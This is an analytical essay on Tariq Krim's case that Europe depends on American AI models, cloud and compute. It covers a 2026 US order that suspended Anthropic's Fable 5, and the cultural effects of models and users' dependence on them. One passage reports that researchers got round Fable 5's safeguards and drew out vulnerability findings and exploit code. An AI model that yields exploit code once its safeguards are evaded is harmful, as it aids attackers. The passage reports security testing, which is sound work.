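# Tariq Krim on generative AI and Europe's dependence on American models

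## Who Tariq Krim is and how he explains Europe's digital dependence

Tariq Krim (born 1972) is a French internet entrepreneur and newsletter writer who has campaigned for more than two decades for France and Europe to control more of their digital technology. He argues that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) extends American technological power because Europe depends on models, computing and cloud services it does not control.

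A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other companies use to build many products and services. The GPT models behind ChatGPT are examples. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run such a model, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The cloud is computing and storage that users rent from a provider's data centres. A French company that adds an AI assistant to its product may rent the model from one American firm and the machines from another, and the assistant stops working if either withdraws.

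Digital sovereignty broadly means a state's ability to make its own decisions about the digital systems it relies on, but writers disagree on how much a state must own or build to have it. According to *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sovereignty over AI can mean control of a country's data, software, hardware and infrastructure, so that AI fits domestic law and interests. Some experts mentioned in the article would reserve sovereign systems for critical uses such as defence and health care.

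### Career and interests

Krim began as a journalist. In the early 1990s he moved to San Francisco and covered the birth of the web for Radio Nova and then for the financial daily *La Tribune*. He later tried to build the kind of European consumer product whose absence he now laments. In 2005 he founded Netvibes, which let people assemble a personal start page from small modules fed by other sites. In 2009 he and Romain Huet founded Jolicloud, which made an operating system that worked through the web and kept users' files online, so that a cheap or old laptop was enough. Krim says in *About Me* that it pioneered features now standard on devices such as Google's Chromebooks.

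Krim was also a vice president of the National Digital Council, which advises the French government, from 2013 to 2016. During the same period he carried out a government mission on software developers, and recommended that the state promote French developers, appoint a chief technology officer and create a visa for digital talent. The official biography on his *Press* page describes the 2013 mission as key to the launch of La French Tech, the state's programme and brand for start-ups, though La French Tech is one of the main targets of his later criticism. In May 2023 he testified before a French Senate inquiry into TikTok.

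His current businesses mostly serve people interested in his argument. He runs Cybernetica, a French-language newsletter on technology and geopolitics, and The Sovereign Way, a newsletter and private think tank that helps leaders and organisations cope with digital uncertainty. He also takes speaking engagements. Demand for all of this plausibly rises with worry about dependence. ISAI, a start-up investment fund he co-founded in 2008, belongs to the sector that would gain if French buyers favoured local suppliers. By contrast, Human Intention, a design lab he founded for products that connect people and AI, and The Media Company, a film studio he co-founded for the age of generative AI, look more like customers of AI models than competitors to their makers. He lists no cloud host or model developer among his ventures.

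### From Minitel to rented platforms

In *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée* ("Digital sovereignty, a missed opportunity"), Krim (2023) explains how France became digitally dependent, and blames naivety, misjudgement and a lack of courage. The article appeared that September in the *Annales des Mines*, a review with ties to the French economy ministry, in an issue on ten years of debate about digital sovereignty. It is mainly a history of France, though Krim extends it to Europe at several points.

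Krim's history starts with France, which became one of the world's leaders in computing after the Plan Calcul, a state programme of 1966. The country could deploy fixed, satellite and mobile networks, and undersea cables, almost entirely with its own manufacturers. Public research teams developed Transpac, a network that sent data in packets under the X.25 standard, and the Minitel, a home terminal that gave the French online services years before the web. Krim concedes that this was a closed environment, in which manufacturers, standards bodies and telecoms operators set the pace of innovation in advance.

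The internet upset it. Part of the French business elite, he writes, embraced the ideal of a network open to all, criticised the Minitel and demanded that France join the internet immediately, without checking whether French telecoms companies could prosper there. Technical control of the network remained essentially American. Thomson and Alcatel, the big names in French electronics and telecoms equipment, vanished or broke apart. Politicians regarded them as ordinary manufacturers, he says, although companies like these held patents essential to digital formats such as MP3 and MPEG. Privatisation and competition pitted France Télécom's research laboratories directly against Silicon Valley.

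Krim then describes what he calls the *dénumérisation*, or "de-digitalisation", of the state. Ministries and large companies handed software development to consultancies and IT service firms, and replaced staff who could write custom systems with off-the-shelf products. An organisation without programmers has trouble judging the software it buys, let alone replacing it. At the same time, American start-ups were hiring the best French engineers.

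Krim dates the turning point to 2007, when the iPhone came out. Europe lost its lead in mobile phones, and Silicon Valley came to dominate the screens people use to reach online services, the cloud that holds their data, and the social networks that record who knows whom. The internet economy became a rental business. Companies that wanted to grow quickly paid for search placement, social media promotion, a place in the app stores and cloud capacity. They got these mostly from Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, which the French call Gafam.

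Krim says La French Tech adopted this way of growing as national policy. Many companies in the CAC 40, the main Paris share index, moved priority functions into American clouds, hoping to become as agile as the companies that ran them. The state moved last, under a "cloud at the centre" doctrine that required some public services to move to the cloud. A security standard called SecNumCloud and a complicated legal arrangement were meant to let administrations use American clouds under French licence by 2024.

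### The trouble with counting unicorns

A unicorn is a start-up valued at more than one billion dollars, and governments across Europe have treated the number of unicorns as a measure of digital success. According to Krim, the world had 1,191 unicorns in October 2022, worth $3,853 billion in total.

| Country | Unicorns | Value ($ billion) | Share of world value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 644 | 2,074 | 53.8% |
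| China | 172 | 669 | 17.4% |
| United Kingdom | 46 | 208 | 5.4% |
| India | 70 | 203 | 5.3% |
| Germany | 29 | 81 | 2.1% |
| France | 24 | 58 | 1.52% |

Population explains some of the gap. The United States has about five times as many people as France, but it still has between five and six times as many unicorns per person.

Krim criticises the use of unicorns as a measure of success, as well as Europe's results by that measure. The investor Aileen Lee introduced the term in 2013, and in his reading it stood for the extreme rarity of companies able to monopolise a sector. Europe lost sight of that rarity and kept only the billion-dollar threshold. A valuation measures what investors will pay for a share in a company, not who owns the data centres, app stores and advertising channels that the company has to pay for. A start-up that raises money to buy fast growth passes part of it on to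 American platforms, so a country can reach its target for unicorns and end up more dependent than before.

Krim sees a cultural failure behind the policy. He argues that very few people can build exceptional software. American investors support them through years of losses, he says, while French investors and institutions press for early profit and misunderstand how important the product is. Many of the most talented left for the United States in the 2010s. He names Algolia, Dataiku, Snowflake and Hugging Face among the companies of French origin that they built there.

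### Ukraine, sovereignty and resilience

At the end of the article, Krim writes that Ukraine moved the core of its digital state to Amazon and Microsoft before the war, and he concludes that the cloud is now a tool of geopolitical bargaining. His reasoning is presumably that a government that keeps its records and services on a foreign company's machines depends on the goodwill of that company and of the company's own government, which can give it orders. He says France could build infrastructure independent of Gafam. Otherwise it will be negotiating a security pact with those companies, as many European countries are, with economic costs and political drawbacks that nobody has yet established.

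Krim's other lesson is that France needs a fallback whichever course it takes. He calls this resilience and defines it as the capacity to run a minimum service if a digital conflict like Ukraine's reaches Europe, with sabotage of undersea cables, cyberattacks and jamming of communications. A state can have some resilience without much sovereignty, which is the power to decide for itself. It could, for instance, keep a basic local copy of its tax or health systems while its daily work runs on Microsoft. Krim sees resilience as the least that European states owe themselves if they will not pursue a real policy of sovereignty.

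Ukraine is a less clear-cut example than Krim suggests. Its parliament allowed state data to be moved to foreign clouds only days before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and much of the transfer took place after the invasion had begun. American clouds were the fallback that kept the data out of reach of Russian missiles. When the attacker is a country other than the United States, foreign hosting can make a state more resilient even as it makes it less sovereign. Krim's warning is strongest for a dispute with the United States itself.

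### How well the history holds up

Krim's outline is sound, but some details are wrong. Nobody disputes the Minitel's success, the opening of the French telecoms market, the decline of Thomson and Alcatel or the American lead in phones and cloud. However, Krim dates Prime Minister Lionel Jospin's Hourtin speech embracing the internet to 1999, but Jospin gave it in August 1997. He also writes that the W3C and the Linux Foundation, the bodies behind the web and Linux, moved to the United States, but both started there. These errors have little effect on the larger story, although correcting the second removes one of his examples of Europe losing what it had.

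A recent National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence offers some support for his picture of the state. It held 45 hearings before its closing session on 8 July 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026). *Synthèse rapport commission d'enquête numérique*, the summary by the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, singles out Microsoft, VMware and Oracle as the software on which French administrations depend. It also reports that they turn mainly to French suppliers for business applications, the programs that do a ministry's particular work, with weak points in some ministries. These findings fit Krim's account of outsourcing rather well, though they fit less well with any suggestion that American products have replaced everything.

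His causal claims are more open to argument. He counts "triple play", the bundle of internet, telephone and television over one line, among the national successes, but Free, a newcomer let in by the opening of the market, brought it to French homes in 2002. Competition may have served the country even if it hurt the old laboratories. Adopting the internet more slowly might not have saved the manufacturers either, since by his own account they worked in a closed system.

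The claim about rented platforms has a similar weakness. Airbnb, Snap and Dropbox, three of the American unicorns he names, also rented cloud services as they grew, and this did not hold them back. They also had more capital, a large home market and suppliers under their own government. The lack of the first two helps explain why European companies stay small, but only the third concerns sovereignty, and the article tends not to distinguish them. Germany, without La French Tech, had 29 unicorns to France's 24, which suggests that French policy mistakes explain only part of the result.

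Julien Nocetti, the researcher who coordinated the Annales des Mines issue *La souveraineté numérique* (2023), criticizes this kind of account more broadly in his introduction. He describes a widespread reading in which Europe is a "colony" or a vassal that has almost dropped out of digital history. He finds it pessimistic but partly true, since European countries helped the foreign platforms to expand and sent their own production abroad. He contrasts it with a more hopeful reading, in which the value of European technology companies had quadrupled in seven years and Europe had more software developers than the United States. Nocetti thinks the solution is for Europe to be able to choose whom it depends on, which is a less demanding goal than independence. Krim does not really make clear in his article which of the two he wants.

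### From the cloud to AI

The article mentions AI only twice, once in a list of technologies that French engineers helped American companies develop and once in a footnote on European regulation. It does not mention ChatGPT, which was then ten months old, so an account of his argument about generative AI has to draw on later texts.

Krim mentioned AI when presenting his work during ChatGPT's first year, but no opinion of the product can be dated to that year. The contributor's note for his September article, in Annales des Mines' *Ont contribué à ce numéro* (2023), described his "Slow Web" movement as promoting a calmer use of digital technology and artificial intelligence. It also said he had just launched Cybernetica, then a publishing house and think tank, to study how digital technology and AI affect geopolitics, culture and defence.

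By 2025, the link to the older history is explicit. The description of *The AI Infrastructure Crash*, a recording of Krim's appearance at that year's Adopt AI Summit in Paris, begins "Europe invented the web, then handed over the keys". It then covers a shortage of GPUs, the chips that supply most AI compute, and the need for infrastructure that Europe controls.

In 2026 AI takes up most of his newsletter. The posts leading up to Cybernetica's *L'antichambre de la singularité* (2026), at the end of August, deal with AI companies' finances, Chinese models and what he calls a "cognitive divide". *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict non-US users' access to its most advanced model. On 15 June Krim published "Embargo sur l'intelligence" ("Embargo on intelligence"), whose subtitle describes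 a world in which a person's passport decides how productive they can be. He had worried in 2023 about where a state keeps its records, but he was now writing about a rented service that people use to do the work itself.

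## Whether American control of models and computing gives Washington power over Europe

Krim published "Embargo sur l'intelligence" three days after the US government's order to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In the subtitle on Cybernetica, he welcomes readers to the age of the "cognitive splinternet". A splinternet is an internet divided along national borders, so the phrase presumably means that people in different countries would have different AI models to help them think.

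Most people who use a leading American model don't have a copy of it; they send requests to a data centre where the model runs. The company that runs it can raise the price, change the terms or close an account, and its government can order it to do so. A French manufacturer that imported an American lathe in 1960 could keep using it even if relations worsened, but a French law firm that reorganises its work around a rented model can no longer use that model once the supplier closes its account.

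The case that American control gives Washington power over Europe is stronger for access to models than for their price. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's prices can switch to OpenAI or Google, but all three companies have to obey Washington.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to only a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

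On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. An export control is a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is probably why the order covered those employees.

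Reports differ on who lost access. Szczepanski (2026) wrote in *Fable 5* that Anthropic had suspended the model for all foreign users, and several other accounts also mention only non-Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for all its customers, Americans included. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a European customer could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening.

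The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested other models on that exploit and found that all of them could produce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but the comparison is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the order withheld little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

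### Europe's reaction and the return of access

The European Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty days earlier. On 15 June the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government and succeeded the council where Krim was once vice president, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note on the order. The council wrote that the "kill switch", the power to turn off a service remotely, had become real. Bergen and Nussbaum reported for Bloomberg, in *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*, that the ban asserted a broad and unprecedented authority over the technology.

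G7 leaders were meeting that week in Évian, France. Around the opening dinner, delegates raised with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) cited three diplomatic sources for this account in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The summit closed on 17 June with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on AI, but Constantin (2026) found no binding outcome in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

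According to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said it was in both sides' interest that citizens and companies could safely use the best models. She was asking for dependable access to American models, while some in the sovereignty camp took the order as a reason to do without them.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5, including for Glasswing's foreign partners.

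In a letter reported by 9to5Mac, Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence after agreeing to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also promised American officials expanded early access to its most capable new models and computing power for their research. European governments were not party to the settlement, although their citizens had also lost access.

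The episode shows that the US government can interrupt a service Europeans use, and do it within hours. It is much weaker evidence that the government can use such an interruption to make Europe change a policy, because nobody has reported that Washington asked Europe for anything in return for lifting the order. The nearest thing to leverage came at Évian, where allies had to ask an American minister for an exemption.

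### Was an OpenAI model banned as well?

On 28 June Krim wrote in a subtitle that Washington had banned both Fable 5 and "ChatGPT 5.6". The government had not banned OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and ChatGPT is the name of the company's product, not the models.

OpenAI announced on 26 June, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that it would limit the models to a small group of trusted partners at first, at the government's request, and release them more broadly in the coming weeks. The restrictions were tighter than the company had expected, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), with around 20 partners at launch and government approval for each customer. The Commerce Department cleared the general release after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. Nobody lost a model they already used, and most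 Americans had to wait as long as Europeans did.

Krim's mistake does not defeat his argument, and in one respect what actually happened supports it better. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI delayed a major product at officials' request when no binding standards for such releases existed, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A European company waiting for the model had no published rule to consult and no formal decision to challenge.

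### Prices and the possible bubble

Krim's main point in that subtitle was about money. He wrote that Washington had not killed the goose that lays the golden eggs but had forced customers to look at the price of each egg. The eggs are tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill most business use. OpenAI charged $30 for a million tokens of output from Sol, its best GPT-5.6 model, and $6 for the same number from Luna, its cheapest. A company whose software agents work all day can use a great many tokens.

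Members of the French council think AI companies have heavily subsidised access to good models so far, and that prices are likely to rise when OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Krim had been following the same rush to go public since May. If prices rose, a European customer that had rebuilt its work around cheap tokens would have to pay whatever the new shareholders required or go through the trouble of switching.

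So far, though, competition has pushed prices down. OpenAI priced Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 series, at half the price of GPT-5.5 for roughly the same performance. Customers who are satisfied with an earlier model's performance have been getting it more cheaply, and sellers seem to have rather weak control over prices. That control would become stronger if one company's models became much better than the rest, or if work came to require the newest model.

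Krim also doubts that the boom will last. On 5 July he asked whether the industry was on the edge of a bubble or at the start of another headlong rush. By 2 August, in a post about the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, he was describing an AI crash as on its way. This is in slight tension with the word "embargo", since an embargo hurts only if the goods are valuable. The two views are compatible if investors have overpaid for companies whose services customers still need. A crash could then cut Europeans off without any order from Washington, because a supplier in trouble may raise prices or drop products. It could also make a lot of computing power available cheaply, which would help anyone trying to build an alternative.

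### Where a cut-off would hurt, and how fast

A European business that uses AI depends on several layers of technology, and an American order would work differently at each one.

Most AI developers train and run their models on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. Washington already restricts sales of the best ones to China. If it did the same to Europe, the chips already installed would keep working, and a shortage would build up over months and years as models grew and hardware aged. Europe also has something to bargain with, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

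The International Energy Agency estimates that Europe accounted for about 15% of the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2024, and the United States for 45%. Europe's share of the largest AI facilities is probably smaller. European operators told Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm, who write about Europe and AI, that they would not build at scale without subsidies. Data centres in France are subject to French law, which the French council thinks may help in negotiations with Washington. But its members add that hosting an American company's service in France would not stop the company from switching it off.

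Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025 and European providers about 15%, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. A full cut-off of cloud services would do more damage than one at any other layer, since it could stop payrolls, hospital records and websites on the same day, including many that use no AI. Moving a large system to another provider typically takes months. The French council considers a large-scale or long cut-off unlikely, but cites two smaller cases. Adobe suspended services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and obtained a licence to resume within weeks. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services under US sanctions.

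Europe has its own model developer in Mistral, a French company, but by Garicano and Grimm's comparison, its reported revenue was under 1% of Anthropic's in June 2026. Finger estimated in 2025 that America's ten largest AI companies had about nineteen times the market value of Europe's ten largest. Both figures give an idea of how unequal the suppliers are, though neither measures share of the European market. Events in June showed how quickly access to a model can end. A program that sends requests to a withdrawn model stops getting answers at once, and its owner has to redirect it to another model and check that the results are still good enough. Models with published parameters are safer because users who have downloaded them can keep running them.

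A European application has little protection from American control if it sends its requests to an American model. Many companies buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from Anthropic. When Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own platform, it could promise only to restore the model on those three clouds as quickly as possible.

In principle, compute is easier to replace than this list suggests. Krim titled a post of 18 May "Anthropic and the era of fungible compute". Compute is fungible when a developer can run the same work on any supplier's machines. Google, which has its own models to train, is selling Anthropic millions of chips. A European developer could in theory buy capacity too, but it would have to outbid Anthropic, and most of the sellers would still be American.

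The June order affected only two products at one layer. In 2023, Krim's standard for resilience was keeping a minimum service running. The order did not really test Europe by that standard, because the older Claude models and every competing model still worked.

### The case for ordinary dependence

Garicano and Grimm (2026) responded to the order within two days in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, published on the blog Silicon Continent. They argue that American control over models is no greater than American control over consumer and business software. Google made a lot of money from Europe over twenty years, and Europeans got Maps, Gmail, Search and YouTube. They write that AI may matter much more to the economy, but that the dependence is of the same kind.

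They argue that poorer countries have always caught up by importing foreign technology. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost much of the twentieth century trying to replace imports with domestic products, while Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing. They also think heavy use of American technology protects the user, because American companies will lobby against restrictions that would lose them European customers. Nvidia, for example, has lobbied for permission to sell its chips in China.

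Krim could accept the comparison with software but disagree about what follows from it. He was already warning about dependence on American clouds in 2023. If Washington has the same power over models as over office software, Europe may have two problems, and the cases of Adobe and Judge Guillou show that the older one is real.

Garicano and Grimm also weaken the comparison themselves. They found Opus 4.8 painful to use after Fable 5, and they argue that in business, law and finance a tiny improvement in performance can bring an enormous gain. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, Fable 5 completed 16.1% to a professional standard, about double the score of Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Losing such a tool for a year while American competitors kept it would be worse than changing email provider. In June the American competitors lost access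 too, so Europeans did not fall behind.

The lead may not last a year, however. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open-source ones less than a year. If he is right, European users would lose only a temporary advantage with each cut-off, which would be serious for a bank defending itself against hackers but tolerable for most offices. Garicano and Grimm are less sure that competitors will keep up, since the companies with the best models can use them to improve faster. If competitors do fall further behind, an embargo would hurt Europe more.

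Their history of imports partly supports Krim. South Korea and Taiwan bought foreign technology, but their governments also promoted domestic manufacturers until they could compete. The factories stood on their own soil and kept running after the purchase, whereas a subscription works only as long as the supplier provides it. The history is still evidence against refusing American models before Europe has comparable ones, because European companies would fall behind while they waited. *The smart second mover*, another post on the Silicon Continent blog, warns as Krim does that European industries will become mere users of foreign AI while a few Silicon Valley gatekeepers extract the value. It recommends fast adoption and competition between suppliers, which would help with price but do little about an order from Washington that applied to all of them.

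Nvidia had to lobby because Washington had restricted its sales to a huge market. The order against Anthropic came even though its models had hundreds of millions of users. Commercial pressure may have helped end the order quickly, although the official reason for lifting it was Anthropic's promises on security.

The sharpest disagreement is over why the government acted. Garicano and Grimm inferred from the early reporting that officials wanted to shut the model down for everyone and used export controls because they were the easiest legal tool. The GPT-5.6 delay fits that reading, since it held back Americans and foreigners alike over similar cybersecurity worries. The return of Mythos 5 fits it less well, because American organisations regained access first. On the whole, security seems to explain the government's action in June better than a wish to put pressure on Europe does.

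The more narrowly targeted restrictions that Garicano and Grimm expect, and present as reassuring, could be worse for Europeans. The June order hurt the United States as well because it took the model away from American companies. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of users. Once those controls work, the government could cut off foreigners and leave Americans connected, and it would have less reason to relent after nineteen days.

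## What reliance on American models could do to language, culture and independent thinking

The June order showed what Europeans lose when an American model stops working, but some writers worry more about what happens when the model works well and people use it every day to write, look things up and make decisions.

Krim wrote about thinking shortly before the order. On 1 June 2026, a year before the French presidential election, he asked in a subtitle on Cybernetica whether a minimal strategy might come down to sovereignty, cybersecurity and "cognitive autonomy". On 7 June he wrote in another subtitle that a "cognitive divide" from above was following the one from below. Neither subtitle defines its term, and the second doesn't say who is on which side of the divide. In *Tariq Krim, tech entrepreneur with a soul*, Krim also lists "AI and cognitive autonomy" among his fields, again without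 a definition.

Others have used similar terms. By 2021, the communication scholar Kiyindou had written about a cognitive divide in *De la fracture numérique à la fracture cognitive*, as a successor to the digital divide between people who can use information technology and people who can't. *The Memory Wars* (2025), an essay on AI assistants that remember their users, defines "cognitive sovereignty" as the ability of individuals, groups and nations to keep their autonomy in thinking. Krim may mean something close to this by cognitive autonomy, but the essay's arguments are not his.

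Krim has said more about culture, though mostly about how it reaches people. In an account of his career, he writes that his fight for digital sovereignty "began with culture", when he saw the French government defend closed music platforms instead of promoting MP3, a format created in Europe. In 2000 he had launched GenerationMP3, a site for people interested in new ways of distributing music, and he advised independent record labels and film producers about the internet. The dispute was over who would control the format and sale of music. Winning it would not have settled what people listened to, because an MP3 file can hold a song in French or English equally well. He also says he warned early about "epistemic warfare", which usually means attacks on people's ability to know what is true. Neither the career account nor his 2023 article on digital sovereignty discusses the French language.

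Other Europeans have made the argument about language and values. In *Beyond the French Tech, let's create European digital champions* (September 2023), the start-up founder Thibaud Elzière wrote that ChatGPT was built on American data, rules and values and would carry them wherever it spread. He was arguing for European technology companies, which he builds for a living. PPP ESCP's *AI and the invisible battle of languages* (2025) calls AI a new form of soft power, the ability to attract and influence without force, and warns that French could be marginalised even if the technology companies don't intend it.

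Arguments like these often combine separate claims. A model may work less well in French than in English. It may write excellent French but still treat American life as the norm. Its users may also forget how to work without it, whatever language it uses. Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, for instance, groups uniform language, uniform cultural references and weaker critical thinking under "cognitive standardization", although these effects have different causes and the evidence for each is different.

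### How well models work in French

Most of the text that language models learn from is in English. According to Meta, English made up 89.7% of the training data for Llama 2, a model it released in 2023, and French made up 0.16%. A model is worse at predicting words and constructions that appear less often in its training data. Language models also tend to split French text into more tokens than the same text in English, so a customer who pays by the token pays a little more for the same request in French.

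French made up only 0.16% of Llama 2's training data, but Meta trained the model on two trillion tokens, so that share still comes to about 3.2 billion tokens. Models also transfer much of what they learn in one language to others, so a model trained mainly on English text about photosynthesis can usually explain it in French.

Languages with little text online are affected much more. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 difficult exam questions in each of 29 languages. The models did well in widely used languages and markedly worse in those with little training data, with gaps of up to 24.3%.

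Models have scored nearly as well in French as in English on exams of this kind since the first year of ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 85.5% in English on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 83.6% on a machine-translated French version. The model scored 73.2% in Bengali and 62% in Telugu. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 reached about 98% of its English score in French, about 95% in Bengali and about 80% in Yoruba. The two companies used different translations, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They suggest that the gap with English has narrowed most for languages that started far behind.

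A high score on a translated exam does not show that a model knows France well. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou, Fourrier et al., 2025) found that 28% of the original MMLU questions required culturally specific knowledge. Many of the questions on law and history are about the United States, so a model could do very well on them in French and still be unreliable on French employment law.

European publishers also influence how much French a model is trained on. According to a report on Vie publique, the French state's public information site, owners who close their archives for fear that AI companies will take them give up some of the benefit of services based on French or European data, "and thus our culture". American companies with enough money can pay for access anyway. Publishers have good reason to want payment, but a small European developer may not be able to afford it.

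The complaint that American models work badly in French is, on the whole, weak. It is much stronger for smaller languages, and probably for European regional languages such as Breton.

### American assumptions in good French

A model can pick up assumptions at two stages. The training text contains far more about American schools, courts and holidays than about French ones, so an American example is often the most likely continuation. The developer then tunes the model, typically by training it to produce answers like those human raters prefer. Whoever writes the raters' instructions decides what counts as polite, balanced or harmful.

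The raters needn't be American. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned a forerunner of ChatGPT with about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. If the model seemed American, that probably came more from the training text and OpenAI's instructions than from the raters' own opinions.

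Better command of a language does not reliably bring a model closer to the values of that language's speakers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared answers from Google's Gemma models and several generations of OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. Gemma models with better language skills also came closer to local opinion, while the OpenAI models showed no such relation. The study did not cover French and the models are now old, but it is good evidence that fluency and cultural fit have to be measured separately.

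A model's assumptions matter more if they change what people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States. Participants wrote short texts in English on cultural subjects such as food and festivals, some with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards American style. The model tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. An Indian participant who typed "S" to begin the name of the actor Shah Rukh Khan might be offered Shaquille O'Neal.

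Everyone in that experiment wrote in English, so poor language skills can't explain the result. The experiment probably overstates the effect in France, because France and the United States share foods and holidays such as pizza and Christmas. French critics are concerned with differences in areas such as secularism, labour relations and the role of the state, which an autocomplete experiment about food doesn't measure. Users can also ask for a French point of view, and models generally follow such instructions, but most users won't think to ask when drafting an email.

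### Whether a European model is culturally different

European developers train on much of the same English-heavy web text as American ones and tune their models by similar methods. A European model therefore may not carry European values, even though Elzière's argument suggests it would.

There is some evidence that a model's moral judgements vary with where it was made. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) compared the moral judgements in models' descriptions of prominent political figures, written in the six official languages of the United Nations, which include French. The judgements differed between models from different parts of the world, and between one model's answers in different languages. A French user of an American model may therefore already get somewhat different judgements than an American user does. The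 paper's closer comparisons were among American models and among Chinese ones, and do not establish a distinctly European outlook.

In a smaller comparison, OEP, an observatory for multilingualism in Europe, gave several chatbots a French sentence saying that *l'intelligence américaine* did not confirm Donald Trump's statements. The usual French word for spying is *renseignement*, while *intelligence* normally refers to the mind, so the sentence copies English usage. OEP found that the answer from Mistral, the French developer, was much longer and more nuanced than the others and left room for doubt. This finding rests on one answer to one sentence, and length and caution are matters of style that any developer can adjust.

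French users seem to like Mistral's style. The culture ministry runs compar:IA, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. Its November 2025 ranking put a Mistral model first, ahead of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that did better on most technical tests. Visitors may have preferred its tone, layout or fluent French, but the votes don't show which, nor do they show that the model has French opinions.

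Apertus, an open-weight model released by Swiss public institutions in September 2025, departs further from American practice. Its makers trained it on more than a thousand languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. That should help speakers of small languages, but Rystrøm and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that it also gives a Dutch or French user different judgements from an American model's. It is reasonable to hope that European-built models have a specifically European cultural character, but there is little evidence of it so far.

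### Losing the ability to work without AI

People keep a skill by practising it, and a tool that supplies the finished answer removes the practice. *How AI is rewiring the human brain*, a commentary on a Springer Nature site, describes an environment where people resolve every uncertainty immediately and so put less "training load" on basic mental abilities. French writers have used stronger language. Guidère warns of functional dependence and a gradual loss of autonomy in decisions. In *L'IA est-elle un virus cognitif ?*, Puel (2026) accuses the AI giants of systematically undermining cognition, which he calls the most fundamental common good of any society.

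Much of this debate goes back to one MIT study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna, Hauptmann, Yuan and colleagues (2025). A speaker in La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) cites it as showing that people who change how they read and write more or less abandon some areas of the brain and find it hard to bring them back into use. Fifty-four people wrote short essays while sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, one a search engine and one neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain areas, and after the first session 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, against two of 18 in each of the other groups.

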